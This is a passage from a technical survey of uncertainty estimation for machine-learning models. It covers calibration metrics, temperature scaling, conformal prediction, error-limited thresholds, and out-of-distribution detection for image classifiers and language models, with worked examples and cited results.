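Halving the confidences raises it from 0.20 to 0.27. A low ECE is not enough by itself. A model that gave all eight answers a confidence of 0.625 would have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, and for this model it would be 0.23.

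ECE and the Brier score only make sense for numbers on a probability scale, so they don't apply directly to a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) first converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, but the ECE then depends partly on the conversion. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using AUROC, partly because agreement among a few samples can take only a few values and so shouldn't be expected to match a probability closely.

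### Temperature scaling

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but overconfident. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a temperature $T$, as in text generation. An engineer leaves the model unchanged, runs it on held-out labelled cases, and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest average of $-\log p$ for the correct labels. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.87 to 0.67.

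For one image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits thousands of parameters, raised the original error to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues attribute this increase to overfitting on a small held-out set.

Temperature scaling does not change the model's accuracy, because the most probable option stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction with this property. It also shows that the method works without the logits, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. But temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. If the model makes no mistakes on the set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every later prediction 100% confident. One remedy is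 to forbid temperatures below 1.

Temperature scaling can still change how inputs rank by confidence. In the earlier example, patient A had probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and patient B had 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. At a temperature of 4, their top probabilities are 0.35 and 0.36, so patient A becomes the less certain case. AUROC may therefore change slightly, whereas halving every confidence left it unchanged.

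Language models need a separate calibration check. Mattei and Loureiro report that they are somewhat well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and written reasoning both worsen their calibration. So a temperature fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next.

### Choosing how much to accept

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system accepts, against coverage, the share of cases it accepts, as the threshold changes. Accepting only A and B gives 25% coverage and no errors. Adding C raises the risk to 33%, adding D and E lowers it to 20%, and accepting all eight gives 37.5%. So a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate, at least in a small sample.

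Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this measure gives too much weight to confident errors. In the example, C adds almost ten times as much to the area as H does, because C counts at nearly every coverage level, including levels where the errors are divided by only a few accepted answers. Traub and colleagues instead divide the accepted errors by the total number of cases, so C adds six times as much as H. The new area is the average share of cases that become undetected errors. The change substantially altered the rankings of 13 confidence scores on five of the six data sets they tested.

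### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic version:

1. Take a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the model has not seen, for example 99.
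2. Score each case as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, for example 0.1. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

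The set then has one diagnosis for patient A and two for patient B. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models by using each option's share of the sampled answers as its probability.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the sets are then too large to be of much use.

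The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so it may not hold within each group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right label for group A and never for group B, coverage is still exactly 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single label, which are probably the ones a doctor would most like to act on. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases, actual coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

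The guarantee no longer holds if the data shift, because the 100 positions are no longer equally likely. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model finds its images harder to classify, the new scores will tend to be higher than the calibration scores, and more than 10% will exceed the cutoff. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) weights calibration prompts by their similarity to the new ones. This gave better coverage than the standard method on questions from a different domain.

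The guarantee can fail if the model's settings change after calibration, even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with their parameters compressed to four bits. When calibration used the same settings, average coverage was 0.902 against a target of 0.90. When calibration used other temperatures or levels of compression, coverage averaged 0.639 and fell to 0.508 in the worst case. A low temperature pushes probability towards the top option, so a correct answer in second place can easily fall below the cutoff. One fix is to calibrate under every setting and use the most cautious cutoff, though this makes the prediction sets larger.

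### Turning an error limit into a threshold

Someone who wants one answer, not a set, may prefer a different promise, such as "at most 10% of the answers we accept will be wrong". It is tempting to pick the loosest threshold with an error rate below 10% on the calibration data, but the true rate could easily be higher. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), from the AAAI conference, adds a safety margin:

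1. For each candidate threshold, count the calibration answers it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
2. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method for proportions. The bound is the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time.
3. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

If a threshold accepts 100 answers and four are wrong, the bound is 8.9%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit. If five are wrong, the bound is 10.2% and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only half the limit. A threshold with no errors has to accept at least 29 answers to pass. Strictly, the rule also requires every tighter threshold to pass. Very tight ones can fail just because they accept too few answers, so the search has to start from a threshold that accepts a reasonable number.

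Wang and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the error rate among accepted answers was limited to 15%, the actual rate was 14.2%, and the system kept 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method. With a 19% limit it kept all of them, but the model's error rate was already below that limit, at about 16.5%, with no filtering. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

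A threshold also can't catch errors that the score misses. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, give the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples and Canberra in the other. The normalised entropy of these answers is 0.55, just below a cutoff of 0.58, so the system would accept Sydney. Their method raises the score to 0.62 because the groups of answers look unstable, so the system withholds the answer. But their formula leaves a score of zero unchanged, so it would not have caught the error if all ten samples had been Sydney.

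### Why one threshold may not suit every length

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) suggests that the same entropy value may not mean the same thing in a short answer and a long one, so a single threshold may not suit both. The paper compares a model's entropy at each step of its own writing with its log loss on human text, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token the person wrote. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal on average, so that its uncertainty matches how badly it predicts human text.

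The test covered four families of models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly, while entropy kept rising. This is probably because each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so one odd token makes the text less like anything in the training data and further odd tokens more likely. Larger models did only slightly better on prose. Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting the gap between entropy and log loss to a tenth could take ten billion times as much data, although the gap shrank faster for computer code.

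If an engineer chooses a threshold for mean token entropy using answers of about 50 tokens, it could flag many 1,000-token answers simply for being long. (Tests on unfamiliar text have to match lengths for a similar reason.) The main results are for models that were not trained to follow instructions. That training lowers entropy, and in the largest models entropy fell below log loss, so for chatbots the threshold might instead let too many long answers through. Cao and colleagues did not test error detection, so it is hard to say how much this matters in practice, but checking the threshold separately on short, medium and long answers would take little work.

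### Errors that invalidate a check

The most basic mistake is to choose the threshold using the test labels. A threshold chosen to work best on one sample fits that sample's random quirks, so its results there will be better than they would be on new data. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by choosing the threshold on separate validation data and applying it unchanged to the test set.

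Choosing the sign of the score requires the same care. If high values go with right answers, a researcher can flip the sign, which turns an AUROC of 0.27 into 0.73. This is fine on validation data, but a researcher who picks the sign after seeing the test labels can never report an AUROC below 0.5, so even random scores will look slightly informative on average.

A faulty grader is harder to notice. Most tests on written answers use a program to grade them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any score over another. It also shows that a bad score can look good if the score and the grading errors both depend on the same thing.

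Answer length can distort the evaluation of an uncertainty score. Some graders count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and mark long answers down. The probability a model assigns to a whole answer also falls with length, so a long correct answer can get a high uncertainty score and be marked wrong. The evaluation then counts this as a success for the score. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Under several graders, answer length was itself a competitive uncertainty score. Length ranked last when a language model graded the answers, and language-model grading also agreed best with people on 450 answers. They recommend grading with a language model, preferably not the one that computes the uncertainty, and checking its grades against human judgement for each new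 task.

The grader also affects formal guarantees. On open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough. Their error limit therefore applies only to errors that this test detects, and the test can miss a wrong name in a sentence that otherwise matches the reference.

Finally, a score can work well on average but fail for one group. Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are right. The ECE is zero. But if half the patients have common diseases and half have rare ones, the model could be right for 48 of the 50 common cases (96%) and only 32 of the 50 rare ones (64%). Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the coverage of the worst group. The same can be done for error rates and calibration if each group has enough cases.

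## Flagging unfamiliar inputs to a classifier

A classifier cannot answer "none of these", so engineers who want that option usually add it afterwards. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the known classes in the normal way.
2. Compute an uncertainty score for held-out inputs from the same source as the training data.
3. Set a threshold that accepts most of those inputs, typically 95%.
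4. Score every new input and flag it if the score is above the threshold.

None of this requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what they will be. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for this purpose in 2016 as a simple baseline. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, but Li and colleagues note that MSP is still competitive on newer and harder tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to catch mistakes on familiar inputs, and much of the later debate is about whether one score is suitable for both purposes.

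### New classes and changed conditions

An input may be unfamiliar because its class was missing from training. Researchers call this a semantic shift, and any label the classifier gives will be wrong. In a covariate shift, the class is known but the input takes a different form, as when a model trained on handwritten digits receives typed ones. The model may well still label these inputs correctly.

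It is therefore unclear whether a system should flag changed conditions at all. Li and colleagues think many users would prefer a model that copes with a noisy image, or a scan from another hospital, to one that rejects it. They add that engineers design networks to give the same output under mild changes, so the output is an odd place to look for them. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, are keener on flagging, because medical training data is often too scarce to make a model robust. The right choice probably depends on whether the model still works under the new conditions, which someone can check with a few labelled examples.

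New classes can also be near to or far from the training classes. For a model that identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, Gutbrod and colleagues count instruments from other abdominal operations as near and videos of eye surgery as far. Some cases are harder to categorize. A brain CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease has the same correct label as an MRI scan of that patient, so strictly only the conditions have changed. Gutbrod and colleagues still count the CT scan as near out-of-distribution (OOD), because a classifier trained on MRI scans would probably not work on it.

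Unfamiliar inputs are usually harder to detect when they resemble the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single kind of image. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, one detector in its tests wrongly accepted 1% of images from other domains, but 81% of images from unknown classes in the same domain. This error rate is called FPR@95.

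*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds an especially hard test from labelling errors in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the photographs fit none of the classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The team found 655 such images and tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. The best combination had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Human checkers had already missed these errors, so the images are probably harder to detect than most inputs a deployed system would receive.

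### Prior networks

A classifier of handwritten digits may split its probability evenly for a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, and also for a photograph of a shoe. The prior networks of Malinin and Gales are an attempt to separate these cases. Such a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. It has one positive number $\alpha_c$, called a concentration, for each class. The network's prediction is the average of the distribution:

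$$P(c) = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The total $\alpha_0$ cancels out of the prediction, so it is free to carry other information. Compare two outputs for a problem with three classes:

| | Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) | Dirichlet (100, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Entropy of the prediction | 1.10 nats | 1.10 nats |
| Standard deviation of each probability | 0.24 | 0.03 |
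| Mutual information | 0.265 nats | 0.003 nats |

With Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1), every set of probabilities is equally plausible, including 0.98 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. Malinin and Gales want this output for an input unlike anything in training. With (100, 100, 100), each probability almost certainly lies between 0.25 and 0.42, so the three classes are almost certainly about equally likely. They want this output for an ambiguous input of a familiar kind. MSP and entropy are the same for both outputs, but the Dirichlet distribution is much more spread out in the first.

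An ordinary softmax classifier already fits this description if we set $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the logit. Three logits of 0 then give (1, 1, 1), and three logits of about 4.6 give (100, 100, 100). The logarithm of the total, $\alpha_0$, is the energy score with its sign reversed. But normal training rewards only the right probabilities, so it doesn't give the total any particular meaning.

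Malinin and Gales therefore change the training. The target is a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class for an ordinary training input, and a flat one, with every concentration equal to 1, for an OOD input. The loss penalises the distance between the network's output and its target. This method needs OOD inputs to train on, but the real ones are unknown, so synthetic inputs or a different data set have to replace them.

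Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were tested on detecting pictures of house numbers. MSP from an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.901, while the spread of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution had an AUROC of 0.985. MSP from the prior network reached 0.981, so most of the gain probably came from training on OOD examples rather than from separating two kinds of uncertainty.

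The separation mattered much more once the classes overlapped. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to handwritten digits, in both training and testing, and used handwritten characters from other alphabets as the OOD inputs. The AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584, because the noise made the digits ambiguous too. The AUROC of the Dirichlet distribution's spread fell only from 1.000 to 0.998. This clearly shows that ambiguity and unfamiliarity are different, although the images were tiny and the Dirichlet network had trained on stand-ins for the unfamiliar ones.

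### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. Training rewards the classifier only for finding features (the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits) that separate the known classes, so a cat-and-dog classifier can be confident about an airplane. Uncertainty about which known label fits is different from the chance that an input came from somewhere else. A threshold on that uncertainty will therefore flag some familiar inputs that are ambiguous and miss some unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

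Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have their own class, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that models were noticeably less certain about them than about other ImageNet images, even though the photographs are ordinary members of the training distribution. The AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, was only about 0.6.

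Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger models trained on ImageNet were similarly confident about pictures of striped patterns, and no uncertainty score was much better than guessing at flagging them.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 well-known image models on three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, close-up textures, and photographs of plants and animals. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, meaning it failed to flag about two thirds of the OOD images. Entropy, energy and the maximum logit all averaged over 60%, so changing the score made little difference.

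The same thing happened with text, where most unfamiliar inputs passed as familiar. BART, a language model, had been fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on Multi-NLI, the data set it was trained for. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR@95 was at least 0.95 for all four scores, no better than random guessing. For QNLI, built from questions about Wikipedia articles, Li and colleagues report values above 0.92 in their text but from 0.826 to 0.884 in their table.

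The SNLI result is less serious than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART could be confident about an image caption and also classify it correctly. That counts as a failure to detect a new source, but a user might consider it a success.

High error rates don't prove the conceptual point either, because two different quantities can still be closely correlated. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how much better any detector could do. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, an advantage real detectors don't have. Even the oracle made errors on difficult collections, which suggests that the network had discarded the information needed to tell the images apart. A more flexible oracle might find some of that information, so their term for the remaining error, "irreducible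 error", is a little strong. In one small case, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a detector that used distance from the training features had an AUROC of only 0.537.

### The case against the usual fixes

**Ensembles.** Ensembles and other Bayesian methods can, in theory, flag unfamiliar inputs because plausible models will disagree about inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though new classes are still just as unfamiliar. When they trained the last layer of a network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse with more training data. The objection is probably weaker for deep ensembles, because networks that agree on every familiar input may still disagree on an unfamiliar one, where the training data does not determine their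 output.

In **outlier exposure**, the engineer adds outliers to the training data and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the labels for them. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this improved detection on most new-class tests, though not for handwritten digits, which look very unlike the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by over 10%, perhaps because the model had been trained to be unsure about many unusual images.

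The most natural fix is to add an "anything else" class, which Li and colleagues agree directly addresses the missing option. But the examples in that class have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

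Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, put numbers on this problem. They fitted detectors to the features of trained classifiers, using examples of OOD images, and tested each detector in two ways. In one test, the OOD images came from the same data set as the examples. In the other, they came from a data set that the fitting had left out. The AUROCs below are averages for a linear detector, alongside a score that uses no OOD examples:

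| Known classes | Same OOD data set | New OOD data set | No OOD examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

Most of the apparent gain on ImageNet disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 the detector was worse than one that used no OOD examples. It had mostly learned to recognise a particular data set. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem, so the risk comes from fitting more than one constant. Lee and Kang fitted detectors to finished classifiers without retraining the classifiers, so the result is only indirect evidence about outlier exposure and extra classes, though it would be surprising if those methods avoided the problem.

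**Scale.** Bigger models help. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of MSP was 83.2% for ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% for the largest version of DINOv2, which trained on a huge collection of images from the internet. Even with DINOv2, the oracle left more than 5% error, and real detectors did considerably worse. Some of the apparent progress also comes from several of the best models having first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

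More accurate classifiers aren't always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and finds that a basic level of accuracy generally helps, but raising accuracy further with sophisticated training methods can make detection worse. Which detection score worked best also depended heavily on how the model had been trained.

**Generative models.** A generative model learns how probable each input is under the training data, and this probability can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that detection should depend on the ratio of an input's probability under the OOD source to its probability under the training source. In their example, each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs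 has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although −2 is almost certainly a known input. A terrible model, centred far below zero, gets 0.92 because it treats larger numbers as less probable, which gives the best possible ranking here.

The abstract of the extended version mentions generative models, but the abstract of the ICML conference version, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), does not. There is less disagreement about these models than one might expect, because *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik) defends likelihood ratios as a principled method, and the quantity Li and colleagues want is itself a likelihood ratio. In practice, the method requires a guess about the source of the OOD inputs, which is also the weak point of outlier exposure and the extra class.

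### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

MSP usually detects unfamiliar inputs much better than chance, although it should do no better than chance if training gives a classifier no reason to be uncertain about them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 for softmax confidence on common image tests. More complex methods for capturing uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

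Part of Pearce and colleagues' explanation is how a trained network arranges its classes. Training pushes the features of each class into a tight cluster and spreads the clusters evenly around a centre, like spokes. An input with weak features lands near the centre, where every class is about equally close and confidence is low. The researchers tested this by freezing the last layer in various arrangements while training a network on three handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed around 99.5%, but the uneven arrangements made the network much worse at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

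The rest of the explanation is that a deep network works as a filter. Its layers pick out whatever distinguishes the known classes, and an unrelated image tends to contain little of that, or to contain it in odd combinations. Under some simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues reduce this to one formula for the top probability among $K$ classes:

$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)}}$$

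In this formula, $z$ stands for the features, not the logits. Its length $\lVert z \rVert$ measures how strong the features are, and $\cos\theta$ measures how closely their pattern matches that of the nearest class, where 1 is a perfect match. With ten classes, features with $\lVert z \rVert = 10$ and $\cos\theta = 0.9$ give a probability of 0.9996. If $\lVert z \rVert$ falls to 5 and $\cos\theta$ to 0.5, the probability drops to 0.70, which would normally be low enough to flag.

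In a more exhaustive test, the team trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it labelled most confidently looked roughly like digits.

Pearce and colleagues also measured why softmax confidence fails. With networks trained from scratch on five small image sets, entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884. A score based on the density of training features around an input averaged 0.926. They attribute this 4.2-point difference to two problems with softmax. It can become more confident for inputs beyond the clusters of training features, and it confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to unfamiliar images that had the same features as training images. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, all the scores averaged at least 0.99.

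They caution that their known classes were fairly distinct, so few ordinary images were ambiguous, and that their OOD images came from unrelated data sets.

### Which premises survive

Pearce and colleagues, writing four years before Li and colleagues, weaken the premise that a classifier has no reason to treat unfamiliar inputs differently. It has a reason for some of them, because unrelated images tend to produce weak or odd features. That reason fades when the new class resembles an old one, as with the dogs and cats. Pearce and colleagues do not dispute that label uncertainty and being OOD are different quantities, and they list confusion between the two among the causes of failure. The two groups mostly disagree about how often this difference matters, and they tested on very different kinds of images.

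There seems to be no published rebuttal of Li and colleagues. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) came across another possible reason for poor results, a faulty test, though the paper was not intended as a reply to them. Balachandran's detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing. The test had labelled memos as OOD although the model had trained on them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, AUROC was 0.911.

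Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of data sets for signs of this flaw, which could make detectors in general look worse than they are. Only one pair looked suspicious, and it was probably just hard to separate. Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to explain the results of Li and colleagues. Even with the corrected tests, a classifier that had labels for both groups separated them with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels did as well.

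*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged on whether it discards wrong predictions, not on whether it identifies out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. This makes little difference for inputs from new classes, since any label the classifier gives them is wrong. It matters much more when familiar classes appear under changed conditions, because a confident, correct answer to an unusual input no longer counts as a failure. Someone who accepts this argument can agree with everything Li and colleagues say about OOD detection and still use MSP to look for errors.

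### What these error rates mean in use

The earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, 100 of them OOD, assumed an FPR@95 of 30%. At 60%, which is slightly better than the average Li and colleagues found for MSP, the detector catches 40 of the 100 instead of 70 and still raises 495 false alarms. A person who checks all 535 flagged X-rays will find about one OOD X-ray in every 13. OOD X-rays make up about 0.63% of those the system accepts, compared with 1% of the original 10,000.

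Even a perfect detector would raise 495 false alarms at this threshold, because the threshold rejects 5% of ordinary inputs by design. Accepting 99% of ordinary inputs would cut the false alarms to 99, but the detector would then catch fewer than 40 OOD inputs, possibly far fewer. The balance improves if OOD inputs are more common. If they made up 10% of all inputs, the detector would catch 400 of them and raise 450 false alarms at the original threshold.

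The score is still useful, because checking 535 inputs at random would find only about five OOD ones. Many of the false alarms will also be ambiguous cases that a person might want to look at anyway. But the system accepts 60 out of 100 unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot be the only protection against them.

### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tumour tissue, identifying instruments in surgical videos, and distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on brain MRI scans. The figures below are averages over the near-OOD images, and the last column applies them to 100 such images.

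| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | FPR@95 | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | 0.532 | 91.7% | 8 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.488 | 92.3% | 8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 0.786 | 51.3% | 49 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 0.807 | 48.8% | 51 |
| MDSEns | Features from every layer | 0.961 | 12.0% | 88 |

Random guessing would catch five, so MSP was close to useless. (Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class, allowing for how widely the training features vary in each direction.) The ranking of methods was different on ordinary photographs, where those based on probabilities or logits did better than those based on features. A hospital therefore can't rely on ImageNet results to choose a detector.

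The surgical videos show how MSP can go wrong. When the classifier labelled an instrument from the kind of operation it was trained on as a "grasper", its average probability was 79%. When it gave that label to instruments from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, the average was 94%. The features of the unfamiliar instruments clustered near the grasper class, which seems to have become the default label for tools that fitted no other class. On those images, methods that use probabilities or logits had an average AUROC of 0.34, so flagging confident predictions would have worked better than flagging uncertain ones. For the surgical task, MSP also did worse on images far from the training data (AUROC 0.33) than on near ones (0.50).

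Gutbrod and colleagues warn that MDSEns's strong results may be misleading. The method combines Mahalanobis distances from all the network's layers, including early ones that respond to colours and edges. It was almost perfect at detecting tumour images that came from a different species, laboratory and scanner, but did much worse when only the type of tumour changed, so it seems to detect new equipment more than new disease. It also uses example OOD images to set each layer's weight, which is the kind of fitting that gave Lee and Kang inflated results. A hospital that receives some other kind of unfamiliar image should probably expect it to catch fewer than 88 in 100.

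## Flagging unfamiliar text to a language model

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model has no fixed list of classes and may have trained on much of the public internet. Many companies keep their training data secret. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that training in several stages on different data also makes it ambiguous what should count as in-distribution.

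Researchers choose a reference set of texts and count whatever differs from it as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) uses the term for texts unlike those a system expects in use, even if the model was trained on similar ones. If the reference set is polite conversation, toxic messages are OOD, although any large model has been trained on plenty of them. A question about eye drops could be in-distribution for a hospital's chatbot and OOD for a bank's.

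There are also two texts to score, the one the user sends and the one the model writes back.

### Perplexity

Perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens of a text, is the closest equivalent of maximum softmax probability (MSP). Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported an early test of it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing summarisation model on BBC news articles, then gave it texts from other sources and measured the perplexity of its summaries. The AUROCs below compare perplexity with a distance between internal representations, which is explained later.

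| Source of the text | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.424 means the model was usually more certain about its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than about its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary of a CNN article. A stock sentence like that is easy to predict, which may partly explain the low perplexity.

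The perplexity of the input has a similar weakness. Hofmann and colleagues measured it with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a large public collection of text. AUROC was 0.99 for tweets and 0.86 for clinical notes, but 0.48 for companies' annual reports. Annual reports are formal and repetitive, so a model can probably predict them well even if it has trained on few of them. The "wrong question" objection to classifiers applies here too, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and text from an unfamiliar source can be very predictable.

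### Comparing two models

Likelihood ratios require a guess about the source of the OOD texts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the original pretrained model as the guess, since it represents language in general:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high ratio of the pretrained model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's likelihood suggests that the text $x$ is unlike the fine-tuning data. For example, an engineer might fine-tune a model on legal documents. A contract has a log-likelihood of −200 under the pretrained model and −150 under the fine-tuned one, while a short recipe has −120 and −125. The recipe looks more familiar if the engineer uses only the fine-tuned model's log-likelihoods. But the logarithm of the ratio is −50 for the contract and +5 for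 the recipe, which correctly identifies the recipe as less familiar. Length and general difficulty affect both likelihoods, so their effects mostly cancel in the ratio.

In one test, the reference texts were posts from online discussion groups and the OOD texts were sentences from film reviews. The raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, so nearly every review sentence scored as more familiar than nearly every post. The posts were much longer, which lowered their likelihood. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

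The ratio was less impressive on virtual assistant requests that matched none of 150 known types. It scored 0.917, compared with 0.821 for raw likelihood and 0.982 for a method that used the labels of the known types.

The ratio also relies on OOD texts being ordinary language. On a collection of spam text messages, raw likelihood did better than the ratio (0.960 against 0.866 for the same Llama model). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which don't resemble normal language. On spam emails from the Enron collection, the ratio did much better, at 0.991 against 0.721 for raw likelihood.

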